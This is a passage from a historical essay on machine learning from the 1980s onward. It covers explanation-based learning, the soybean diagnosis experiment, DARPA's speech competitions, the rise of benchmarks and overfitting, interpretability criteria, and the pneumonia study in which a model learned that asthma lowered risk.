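The one example is a red box, with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, that sits safely on a blue end table. The program begins by proving that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The colours play no part in this proof, so the program drops them. It then works back through the proof to find the most general conditions under which each step would still hold. The box can become any object $x$ with volume $v$ and density $d$. The table has to remain an end table, because the proof used the standard weight of end tables. This gives a new rule:

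- IF $y$ is an end table AND $v \times d < 5$, THEN it is safe to stack $x$ on $y$.

A program that only compared examples would have had to consider a vast number of simpler features before trying volume times density. It also could not have justified the result, since no number of safe stacks proves a general rule. The same method of generalizing from one example works in calculus. After $\int 7x^2\,dx$ is solved by moving the 7 outside the integral sign, a program can conclude that this step is useful for integrating any constant times a power of $x$ other than $x^{-1}$.

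The program could have deduced everything in the new rule before it saw the box. The rule is useful in practice because it lets the program check a stack directly from features it can measure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this by requiring the learned rule to be in a usable form, and remark that otherwise "there would be nothing to learn". Any errors in the program's starting knowledge also carry over into the rule. If a particular end table weighs only 2 and nobody has told the program, the rule will approve a box that weighs 4. Someone still has to write the starting knowledge down, so explanation-based learning could only partly relieve the bottleneck.

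### The soybean experiment

To replace interviews, learned rules would have to be about as good as those experts gave. Michalski and his colleague R. L. Chilausky tested this in 1980 by directly comparing the two ways of acquiring knowledge on soybean diseases (reprinted as Michalski and Chilausky, 1999).

Plant pathologists supplied the first set of rules by describing how they made each diagnosis. A learning program derived the second set from 290 cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers tried both sets on 340 other cases. The cases covered fifteen diseases, and each case had 35 attributes, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. These counts come from letters that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*.

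The experts' rules weighted the signs of each disease rather than being simple if-then statements, as Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. Significant signs counted for 80% of the score and confirming signs for 20%. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were an outbreak in August or September, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper side of the leaf. The confirming signs were low rainfall and at least normal temperatures. A plant with all three significant signs and one confirming sign scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scored 0.79 for downy mildew. The system listed every disease that scored within 0.2 of the highest, so it suggested both, with powdery mildew first.

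| Result on 340 cases | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

In the first row, the pathologists' rules gave about 244 correct diagnoses and the program's rules gave about 332. The difference in the second row is much smaller, so the pathologists had described the right signs for nearly every disease. Their rules were worse at deciding between diseases with similar signs. The program had also learned from diagnoses made by pathologists. The experiment therefore suggests that specialists can be better at making judgements than at explaining them, which was the new field's best argument for learning from cases.

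The exact size of the gap is less certain. Michalski and colleagues chose the scoring method and the minimum score for each set of rules by experiment, and they do not mention setting aside separate cases for this. Ten years later, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who wrote the letters, tried to check some of the experts' rules by hand on an archived copy of the data and could not reproduce the published results. In 144 archived cases, the stem was recorded as both normal and fallen over. She concluded that the copy differed from the original data and that someone had probably reversed the yes and no values. Correcting this and other contradictions made little difference to her own results. She also found that the experts' rule for one root disease required less rain than normal, whereas all ten archived cases of the disease had more. If the original test contained the same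 mistake, it would have lowered the experts' score, but such mistakes would have to be common to account for a gap of 26 percentage points.

### What the founders wanted

The workshops had taken place about every two years by 1986, when the community started a journal, *Machine Learning*. Langley explained in his opening editorial that the existing journals, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science*, published fewer papers on learning than the amount of research would suggest. He expected some readers to worry that a specialised journal would fragment AI. He answered that nobody can study learning without also studying how a system represents and uses what it learns, so the new field would stay connected to AI and cognitive science.

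The founders had several goals. One was to automate the construction of expert systems, which Quinlan's article in the first issue addressed directly. Another was to find general principles of intelligence. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell pursued this with Soar, a single architecture that they wanted to handle the full range of human tasks and learn in every part. Another goal was scientific discovery, although Langley admitted that it was not learning in the narrow sense. Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon contributed an article on a program that retraced the reasoning of early chemists.

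The last goal was to explain how people learn. Only a minority of the field was interested, so Langley devoted another editorial to it that year, *Human and Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986). He thought the others were missing something. Psychologists had established, for example, that children go through a stage of saying "foots" and "runned", but hardly anyone had written a program whose learning followed the same course. He did not insist that every program should imitate people, since aeroplanes are useful even though they imitate birds poorly.

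Langley told prospective authors that most papers should describe a running program that improved over time. He added that "yet another program" was not enough, and that a paper should reveal principles that applied beyond the program. He welcomed applications but wanted the emphasis to be on basic research. He did not ask authors to show that their program outperformed others on the same data.

He acknowledged that machine learning shared AI's "bias towards symbolic representations rather than numeric ones", though it did not exclude numbers. Its researchers also preferred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to exact algorithms. In his view, these preferences separated AI and cognitive science from pattern recognition and mainstream computer science, and placed machine learning with AI. The 1978 encyclopaedia article had described pattern recognition as one of the approaches to machine learning,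 but eight years later he treated it as a neighbouring field.

### How the name and the methods met

Statistical ideas were already coming in from several directions. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical theory of learning in which a program receives random examples from some source and has to do well on further random examples from the same source. This made it possible to calculate how many examples a program needs. Suppose it chooses from a list of $H$ candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. To keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

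$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With 1,000 candidate rules and 5% for both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, that is about 200. The formula accepts a rule that is slightly wrong, where Dietterich and his colleagues in 1980 had looked for the correct one.

Neural networks returned at about the same time. In the mid-1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and others showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers, a problem Widrow's group had failed to solve in the 1960s. The method works backwards from an error in the output and calculates how much each inner weight contributed to it. Hinton says that several groups had already invented it, and that his contribution was to show that networks could use it to learn useful representations of their own. He demonstrated this with 112 facts about family relationships,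 keeping back eight for testing. In the spring of 1986 he, Mitchell and Newell taught a course on intelligent agents together at Carnegie Mellon that covered both neural networks and symbolic AI.

A few years later, researchers were treating the two kinds of program as competitors at a single task, learning to classify. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) observed that symbolic and neural programs both generally needed examples with known answers, and that researchers usually judged both by their accuracy on new examples. Mitchell regards the arrival of statistical and probabilistic methods as the main theme of the 1990s.

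The phrase "1980s split" therefore reverses the direction of events. Statistical methods had developed largely outside AI since the 1960s. In the 1980s, the field called "machine learning" was part of AI, was biased against those methods, and had a useful role in the expert systems industry. The field and the methods came together from the late 1980s. This also changes whom the second step of the argument about AI safety describes. Many of the people who led machine learning into the 1990s, including Mitchell, Quinlan and Dietterich, were established members of AI who adopted methods from outside it. Nobody had expelled them, and in that respect they resemble safety researchers at AI companies more closely than Rosenblatt does.

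## How machine learning turned to measurable practical problems

In 1986 most machine learning researchers studied programs that learned logical rules or decision trees, and considered little else part of their field. Langley observed that by 1996 their journal and annual conference also covered neural networks, programs that learn probabilities, and programs that store old cases to compare with new ones. Researchers would now consider any method that improved with experience, but the range of tasks had narrowed, largely to classification, in which a program assigns each case to one of a few categories. A new habit of judging programs by their scores contributed much to both changes.

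### Keeping score

According to Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, testing was not a priority in the field's early days. Attitudes changed around 1987. A report on that year's AAAI conference noted that machine learning researchers had become more concerned with validating their claims. Langley had not asked authors for comparisons in 1986, but in 1988 he published an editorial urging them to test performance.

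A group that tests its program only on its own data cannot compare it with other groups' programs. David Aha, a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), addressed this by collecting datasets on a server from which anyone could copy them. The UCI repository came to include measurements of iris flowers, descriptions of mushrooms and the soybean cases from Michalski's experiment. By 2021 it held more than 500 datasets (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and machine learning*). According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, machine learning began to resemble pattern recognition again in the years when Aha was building the collection.

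With shared data, researchers could compare programs in four steps:

1. They choose a question, such as which species an iris belongs to, and a file of examples with known answers.
2. They divide the file into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which it may not use while learning.
3. They run the trained program on the test set and calculate one number, usually the share of correct answers.
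4. They rank the programs by that number.

Without the second step, a program could get a perfect score by memorising the answers. It can also go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a garage has records on twenty cars that would not start, and uses ten of them for training. All three white cars needed a new battery and none of the three blue cars did. The four red cars needed one only if the battery was more than four years old. Three rules fit these cars perfectly:

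- IF the car is white, THEN replace the battery.
- IF the car is blue, THEN keep the battery.
- IF the car is red, THEN replace the battery only if it is more than four years old.

A simpler rule is to ignore colour and replace every battery more than four years old. It gets only eight of the ten cars right, because one white car had a dead two-year-old battery and one blue car had a sound six-year-old one. Quinlan's ID3, in its basic form, would choose the colour rules because colour has an information gain of 0.60 bits on these ten cars, compared with 0.28 for whether the battery is over four years old.

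The other ten cars form the test set:

| Battery age | Colour | Needed a new battery? | Colour rules | Age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | No | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Red | No | Right | Right |
| 3 | Red | No | Right | Right |
| 3 | Blue | No | Right | Right |
| 4 | Red | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Blue | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Red | Yes | Right | Right |
| 6 | White | Yes | Right | Right |
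| 7 | Blue | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Red | No | Wrong | Wrong |

The colour rules get five right and the age rule gets eight. Colour matched the faults in the training set by accident, and basing rules on such a match is called overfitting. A researcher would keep the colour rules to best explain the first ten cars, but drop them to make the best predictions.

Quinlan had already worked on this problem in the 1980s, and Langley counts progress on it among the field's real achievements of the 1990s. Researchers learned to prune unreliable branches from decision trees and to keep the weights in neural networks small. They could also use test scores to compare a tree with a network directly, without first settling what learning was or which of the two resembled thought.

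Pattern recognition researchers had worked this way a quarter of a century earlier. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Laboratories had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards, and Highleyman offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He and his colleague used the characters to test a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, and it got 19.6%. One of the inventors, Bledsoe, then trained his program on characters from forty of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which was probably the first documented split of this kind. The practice faded in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, learning researchers in AI adopted it from the community that AI had separated from.

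### DARPA's competitions

A second push for scoring came from a funder. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to fund speech recognition again but considered it a risky investment. The subject had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes what followed, drawing partly on interviews with the officials involved.

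Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition in 1985. DARPA would define a task and give every team the same kind of data. The teams would run their systems on recordings they had never seen, and the system that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods. Officials called this the Common Task Framework, and critics called it a bake-off.

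Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Two teams entered. Carnegie Mellon University used a system of hand-written rules, and the research company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, the kind of statistical model IBM had been using for speech. To general surprise, BBN's system won narrowly. Five more teams entered the following year, and the statistical model won decisively.

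This arrangement had clear attractions for a funder. Many of the agency's managers could not assess the AI research they paid for. An official history, quoted by Koch and Peterson, describes them judging projects by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" in the room. A word score needed no such interpretation, and it showed how much accuracy had improved since the previous year, which a manager could report as a return on the money. It also made extravagant promises harder to sustain. Because DARPA chose the task, it could direct researchers to problems that the armed forces or industry wanted solved. Under the sharing rule, DARPA got something from the losing teams too.

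The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that a colleague had compared formal evaluation to "being in first grade again". The measure was also crude, since missing "the" counted as much against a system as missing "not". But money was scarce, and researchers took part.

### Customers for classification

In a 1997 footnote, Langley gave three reasons for the narrowing of machine learning. The UCI repository had made experiments on classification very easy. Companies interested in data mining, the search for useful patterns in business records, had rewarded work on it. Finally, many researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from delayed rewards, were attracted by the mathematical elegance of temporal-difference methods. These methods adjust the estimated value of each situation towards the estimated value of the one that follows. Langley was working for Daimler-Benz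 at the time, so he saw the corporate interest first-hand.

Classification suited companies because they already had the data for it. A bank's files show which borrowers repaid their loans, so each loan is an example with a known answer. *How we became instrumentalists (Again)*, a history of this style of work since the Second World War, traces it to applied statistics and database management as well as AI. Its practitioners cared much more about whether predictions came true than about whether a model described the underlying process.

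Reading handwritten digits was one of the clearest successes. The US Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes, and from the mid-1980s Bell Laboratories trained neural networks on digits that the Postal Service supplied. By 1996, after field trials, NCR was building the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to the AI history column in Communications of the ACM. Bell researchers also helped turn a government collection of digits into MNIST, which became one of the best-known machine learning benchmarks. Programs now identify about 99.87% of its digits correctly. The benchmark was nearly the same as the customer's problem, because a bank needs to know which digit a person wrote.

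### The arrival of theory

Several people who had started outside machine learning brought statistical theory into the field. Judea Pearl, an AI researcher known for his work on search, published a book in 1988 on networks that represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Vladimir Vapnik, a Soviet mathematician, moved to Bell Laboratories in 1990 with a theory of when a program that fits its training data will also predict new data well.

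The central idea explains what went wrong with the garage's colour rules. A program that can choose among very many rules is likely to find one that fits by luck. Valiant's formula assumed that one of the $H$ candidate rules on the program's list was exactly right. Without that assumption, if the program has $n$ training cases drawn at random, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ every rule on the list satisfies

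$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a simple bound related to Vapnik's results. With 1,000 cases and $\delta$ at 5%, the last term is about 0.07 for a list of 1,000 rules and about 0.12 for a list of a trillion. A program that searches the longer list must therefore fit its training data about five percentage points better to get the same guarantee. Vapnik replaced $H$ with a measure of flexibility that also works when the number of candidates is infinite.

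In the mid-1990s many researchers adopted the support vector machine, which grew out of this theory. It places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training cases on either side. Koch and Peterson attribute its popularity to its combination of good scores and mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were also popular but hard to train, and by the early 2000s they had lost ground to support vector machines and probabilistic models.

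Theory did much less to justify the benchmarks themselves. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put theirs online and tried program after program on them. This should have made the scores misleading, because a program can do well by chance. If a thousand programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the best will get about 66 right. The essay calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they worked for decades before anyone could say why.

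### The case that benchmarks remade the field

Koch and Peterson make the strongest claim for the change of goals. They argue that AI before the late 1980s was a collection of rival schools with no agreed way to settle their disputes. DARPA then imposed one standard, predictive accuracy on tasks of military and commercial interest, which let researchers make progress without agreeing on what intelligence was. On this account, AI advanced fastest after researchers gave up control of their agenda, and largely because they did. The drawback was that deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, later crowded out the alternatives. It gained more than other methods from extra data and computing power, and accuracy was by then nearly all that counted. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. *The Social Structure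 of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint with a very similar argument, describes benchmarking and deep learning as a symbiosis.

Their evidence consists of 45 interviews, archival documents and a count of methods in about 90,000 papers from fourteen leading conferences. The interviews are valuable because they include the DARPA officials who introduced the competitions, engineers who took part in them and founders of the machine learning journal and conference, though officials and winners may overstate the importance of their own work. The paper count covers 1993 to 2018 and shows several families of methods coexisting until deep learning took off in 2013. This supports the claim about monoculture, but the count starts too late to show how benchmarking affected the field in the late 1980s.

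Giving DARPA the main credit is also difficult because machine learning researchers were already becoming stricter about evidence in 1987, the year of the first speech contest and a year before the decisive one. Their shared data came from a graduate student, and they were mostly classifying plants and patients while DARPA's teams were transcribing speech. The two movements probably reinforced each other in the 1990s, as competitions spread to computer vision and companies began to sponsor them. But the early dates suggest that machine learning researchers started scoring programs largely on their own. They had their own reasons, including a growing number of learning programs and no other way to choose between them.

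### What a score can justify

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the assumptions needed to draw different conclusions from test scores like these. The most modest conclusion is that a program will do about as well on new cases of the same kind. This holds if the test cases played no part in building the program, are a random sample, and are numerous enough. It takes further assumptions to conclude that the program will do well on other datasets or on the task in general, or that people should use it.

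The garage's ten test cars are too few to show reliably that the age rule is better than the colour rules. The two gave different answers on only three of the cars, and the age rule was right each time. If they were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that the age rule got all three right.

ImageNet has provided the best evidence on the harder steps. This collection of photographs in 1,000 categories was the main benchmark in computer vision in the 2010s. When researchers collected a new test set by the same procedure, well-known programs scored about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking also held on a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a benchmark can show which of two methods is better without showing how good either of them is. The scoring could also be odd, because programs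 had five guesses per photograph. A program that offered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a miniature schnauzer got full marks.

*Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains, cites less reassuring evidence. In some studies, the choice of test set decided which method won. In others, random differences between training runs were bigger than the reported improvement. These findings are compatible with the ImageNet studies, which compared landmark programs separated by years of progress, whereas an ordinary paper reports a small gain over its nearest rival. If two programs disagree on 100 of 1,000 test cases, a lead of 0.6 percentage points means that one was right on 53 of those cases and the other on 47. A fair coin tossed 100 times would come up heads at least 53 times about 31% of the time.

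This was already a problem in the early 1990s. In 1993 Robert Holte showed that rules using a single attribute, like the garage's age rule, did nearly as well as more elaborate programs on many of the standard datasets. Drummond also mentions that researchers commonly tuned their own programs carefully and ran competing ones on default settings. The scores from this period are therefore good evidence for large differences, such as BBN's second victory, but poor evidence for many of the small improvements published at the time.

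### How practical the problems were

*Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) gives reason to doubt the common account that machine learning turned to "practical" problems. It surveyed 152 papers from the field's main conference in 2011, of which 148 included experiments. Of the 148, 55 used UCI data, 34 used only UCI or artificial data, and one interpreted its results for the subject the data came from. Wagstaff wrote that researchers had spent years competing to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

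An accuracy score alone did not show whether a program was good enough to use. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. The mix of examples in the data could also mislead. One UCI file on DNA contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although Drummond reports that the real ratio is more like one to twenty. If a program classified 95% of each kind correctly, 95% of the sites it flagged in the balanced file would be real. Among 2,100 natural sites, 100 of them real, it would flag 95 real ones and 100 false ones, so more than half of the flagged sites would be false.

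The complaint predates the 2011 survey and is almost as old as the repository. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, who had helped organise the first workshop and was by then editor of *Machine Learning*, wrote that researchers were measuring accuracy on the Irvine datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

Some readers thought Wagstaff had gone too far. Open Thoughts' *Machine Learning already matters* (2012) replied that one of the projects in Wagstaff's introduction had become the basis of Apple's assistant Siri. *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012) said its writer would not have been at the conference if Wagstaff's description had been accurate. But Wagstaff had acknowledged successes such as spam filtering, and had praised a system that could detect half of all cases of oxygen deprivation during birth early enough for doctors to intervene. Wagstaff complained that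 reviewers did not ask for such results, so a researcher could build a career on test scores without ever meeting a user.

"Practical" therefore describes the work at Bell Laboratories and the speech contests better than it describes much of the academic field. Academic researchers had found problems they could finish and measure, and data sets such as the iris data were practical in the sense that they helped researchers write papers.

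### How much the change of goals explains

IBM's speech group is a useful comparison because its goal, accurate transcription, hardly changed between the 1970s and the 1990s. By the end of the 1990s, veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon groups had produced software that used the same basic approach to transcribe continuous speech on a home computer, instead of a mainframe running overnight. Cheaper processors and storage, along with much larger collections of text, account for most of that difference. The Postal Service's handwritten digits similarly gave neural networks data to learn from. A change in how academics judged papers could not have replaced the hardware or the data.

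The history of neural networks also shows that benchmarks achieve little on their own. Researchers had backpropagation from the mid-1980s and plenty of benchmarks from the early 1990s, yet neural networks fell out of favour. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had nearly the same design as one from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000 and ran on graphics chips made for video games.

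The timing of the shift seems to have depended more on computing power than on better theory. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s. People adopted backpropagation because it worked, although it wasn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Theory did help make statistical methods respectable within AI, and it led directly to support vector machines.

A change in how researchers judged one another's work best explains why they accepted these methods when they did. Shared scores let them adopt a rival school's method without first accepting its theory of intelligence. Linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering", a BBN scientist recalled, even though IBM had been getting results with them for years. Two rounds of an open contest persuaded the linguists. Many researchers were similarly sceptical of neural networks in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of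 Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to start changing their minds.

Data mining brought in money from companies that had records to analyse, while the collapse of expert systems had damaged AI's reputation. John Makhoul of BBN remembered that "AI" became a dirty word. Researchers who needed grants had good reason to offer something measurable under another name. They changed their goals partly because money was short and partly because funders required it.

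The second premise, that statistical learning grew again by turning to practical problems, is therefore about half right. Measurable goals spread statistical methods through AI and probably sped up their adoption by years, but the methods became powerful mainly because computing got cheaper and data more plentiful. Only the learning researchers inside AI turned to practical problems, since IBM and Bell had been working on them all along.

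## What the change of goals displaced and what survived

In the early 1980s, machine learning researchers did considerable work on language, planning and perception. By 1997, as Langley complained, simpler tasks such as classification had largely replaced this work. The third premise of the argument about AI safety is that this change displaced goals that the new rewards did not favour. This is true of some of the field's early goals, but several others that were supposedly displaced had only moved elsewhere.

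### Language, vision and planning

Research on learning for language and vision grew in the 1990s, but Langley complained that the people doing it no longer called themselves machine learning researchers. They were specialists in language, speech or computer vision, so the topics had moved to those fields.

The work changed as it moved into language and vision research. To understand a sentence, a program has to work out its grammar, the meaning of each word and what the words refer to. Language researchers increasingly took single steps, such as deciding from the neighbouring words whether "bank" means a riverside or a business, and treated each as a classification task. Similarly, older vision programs went through stages, from edges to surfaces to whole objects, while a typical learning program of the mid-1990s labelled an image in one step. The original aim of modelling understanding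 as a process with many parts was therefore becoming less common in these fields too.

The displaced approach was losing ground even though its programs did not always score worse. John Zelle and Raymond Mooney's program CHILL learned rules for building up a sentence's grammatical structure one step at a time. Langley reports that CHILL's results were comparable to those of statistical researchers on the same sentences.

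Research on planning fared worse. In the 1980s many researchers studied how a program could plan better with experience, for instance by storing a useful sequence of actions and reusing it as a single step. By 1997 interest in planning had declined within machine learning, and work on stored sequences had "nearly died out". The planning community did about half of what remained, but the decline was mostly displacement.

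Langley found almost nobody, in either community, applying learning to configuration, an omission he called "almost incredible". A lack of customers cannot fully explain this, because the expert system XCON had made its name by configuring computers and commercial interest in such tasks was still growing. The likely reason is the format of the data. A bank's loan file gives one right answer per borrower, whereas a configured computer is a set of parts that have to fit together, often in more than one acceptable way. Researchers had standard methods and ready-made data for the first kind of problem and very little for the second. The field rewarded work on problems that were easy to score, sometimes over problems that companies would have paid to solve.

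### Models of human learning

Explaining how people learn was one of the field's early goals. Langley (2022), in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, writes that early work was closely connected to results from cognitive psychology but no longer is. The goal survived in a small, separate community. In 2011 Langley organised a symposium on "cognitive systems" whose stated aim was to return to the initial goals of AI and cognitive science. Researchers there were still building on Soar, the general architecture from the 1980s, and one described its use in simulated air combat. An attendee wrote in a blog post, EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, that 76 people had registered, an excellent turnout for a first year in the attendee's view.

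Langley gave the symposium several reasons why AI had left its original goals. Faster computers let "dumb methods" succeed on limited problems, numerical measures encouraged small improvements on familiar tasks, and narrow programs made money. He also blamed "theorem envy". According to the blog post, the participants had no settled way to judge a complete system. Standard problem sets did not suit them, and it was no longer enough to show a program working on something new. The writer planned to test his own program for the strategy game StarCraft against people. This community kept its goal and its independence, but it had little evidence of progress to show outsiders.

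### Explanation-based learning

Explanation-based learning derived a general rule from one example and a body of prior knowledge. In 1988 Steven Minton of Carnegie Mellon showed that a planning program using this method could become slower as it learned, because it had to check whether each new rule applied. Suppose a program has learned 500 rules, takes two milliseconds to check each one, and checks them all at each of 100 steps. Checking takes 100 seconds, so if the rules save 60 seconds of search, the program runs 40 seconds slower than it would without them. Minton's remedy, which helped, was to keep only rules that measurably saved more time than they took to check. But the method still needed hand-written knowledge, whereas competing statistical methods could learn from records alone.

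The need for prior knowledge outlasted explanation-based learning. Dietterich (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning*, describes an attempt to predict grasshopper infestations in eastern Oregon from fifty years of population maps and daily readings from about 75 weather stations. The raw data were of little direct use, so Dietterich and a colleague worked through the insect's life cycle. Eggs mature faster in warm soil and usually hatch in May, and a cold spell soon after hatching kills many of the young. No one had recorded soil temperature or hatching dates, so they estimated both from air temperature and gave the learning program the severity of the cold spells that followed hatching. People were now doing by hand the kind of reasoning that explanation-based learning had tried to automate. Dietterich, who reports "very modest success", wanted a system that could do this work from explicit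 knowledge.

### Rules that people could read

The early goal closest to safety research was that people should be able to understand what a program had learned. Michalski, who ran the soybean experiment, made this a formal requirement in 1983. Under his comprehensibility postulate, a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might give after studying the same cases. A person should be able to grasp each part of a description as a single piece of information and put it directly into ordinary language.

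Donald Michie, whose chess problem had led Quinlan to ID3, set out three criteria in 1988. They are easiest to see with the garage that wants to know which cars need a new battery:

- Under the weak criterion, the program only has to use its data to make better predictions on later cars.
- The strong criterion adds that it must state what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as printed rules.
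- The ultra-strong criterion adds that people must be able to use what it states. A mechanic who studies the printed rules should then be able to diagnose cars correctly without the program.

The last of these is a demanding test, because a program can print its rules without teaching anyone anything. It can in principle be measured, but only through experiments on people. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran such an experiment about thirty years later. Their participants could not work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition.

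By 1997 the field accepted any method that improved with experience, so it had in effect settled on Michie's weak criterion. A paper could succeed without anyone understanding the model it described. The field did not need an argument against comprehensibility to drop it as a goal, because accuracy was easier to measure. A researcher can calculate accuracy on a stored file in seconds, whereas finding out whether mechanics have learned anything from a model requires working with mechanics.

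### The pneumonia study

In the 1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh had to decide how much comprehensibility was worth. The project brought pneumonia specialists together with machine learning researchers, including Buchanan and Mitchell. Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 American hospital admissions in 1987. As Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, the project hoped to lower costs by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

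In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The records gave 46 findings for each patient, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. They built the models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, 11% of whom had died.

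Cooper and colleagues judged the models on the decision a doctor would face. Each model ranked the test patients by risk, and the researchers counted the deaths among those it ranked safest. In the safest 30%, about 1,300 patients, every model had an error rate (the share who died) below 1.5%, or fewer than twenty deaths. From the safest 10% to the safest 60%, no two models' error rates differed by more than one percentage point. The researchers estimated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and usually hundreds of thousands, to establish a difference between logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and any of the other models.

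The models differed much more in size:

| Model | Findings used | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on findings chosen by a causal discovery program | 9 | 10 parameters |
| Simple Bayesian classifier | 20 | 136 parameters |
| Learned rules (average of six sets) | 41 | 475 conditions |
| Neural network | 46 | About 600 weights |

The researchers said a weakness of neural networks was that people could not easily inspect what a network had learned or add medical knowledge to it.

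Rich Caruana had been a member of the project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

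Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary treatment, that intensive care reduces this to 5%, and that the overall death rate is 11%. A program trained on the records would learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital then used the program to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and their risk would rise to 20% or more.

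Accuracy scores on these records could not have revealed the mistake. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so treating asthma as a good sign made a model more accurate. All the patients in the 1997 study had been in hospital, so it had no data on people treated at home. Cooper and colleagues had warned that anyone using the predictions would first need to validate them, preferably in randomised trials.

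The project decided against using neural networks on patients, although they were its most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data from the 1997 study, the gap was only about 0.02. That gap is compatible with the nearly identical error rates of 1997, because those covered only the patients who seemed safest, while AUC covers every patient. People who retell the story as a sacrifice of accuracy for safety should add that the sacrifice was very small on one of the two datasets.

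The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in the network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network might have learned to send them home.

Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it. The learned rules, with 475 conditions on average, were hardly smaller than the network, but they were safer because a doctor could read each rule separately and delete it without disturbing the others. The case therefore favours models that people can check and correct in parts, whether symbolic or statistical, and the project went ahead with a statistical one.

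The people who made this choice still cared about accuracy, but they were planning a clinical trial in which an undetected error could have killed someone. A follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), again stressed the importance of the highest possible predictive performance.

### How explanation came back

A few researchers in the 1990s tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. Demand for understandable models returned on a larger scale in the 2010s, when much more powerful learning programs were coming into use in medicine, lending and the courts.

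Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each finding $x_j$, plus a few contributions from pairs of findings:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

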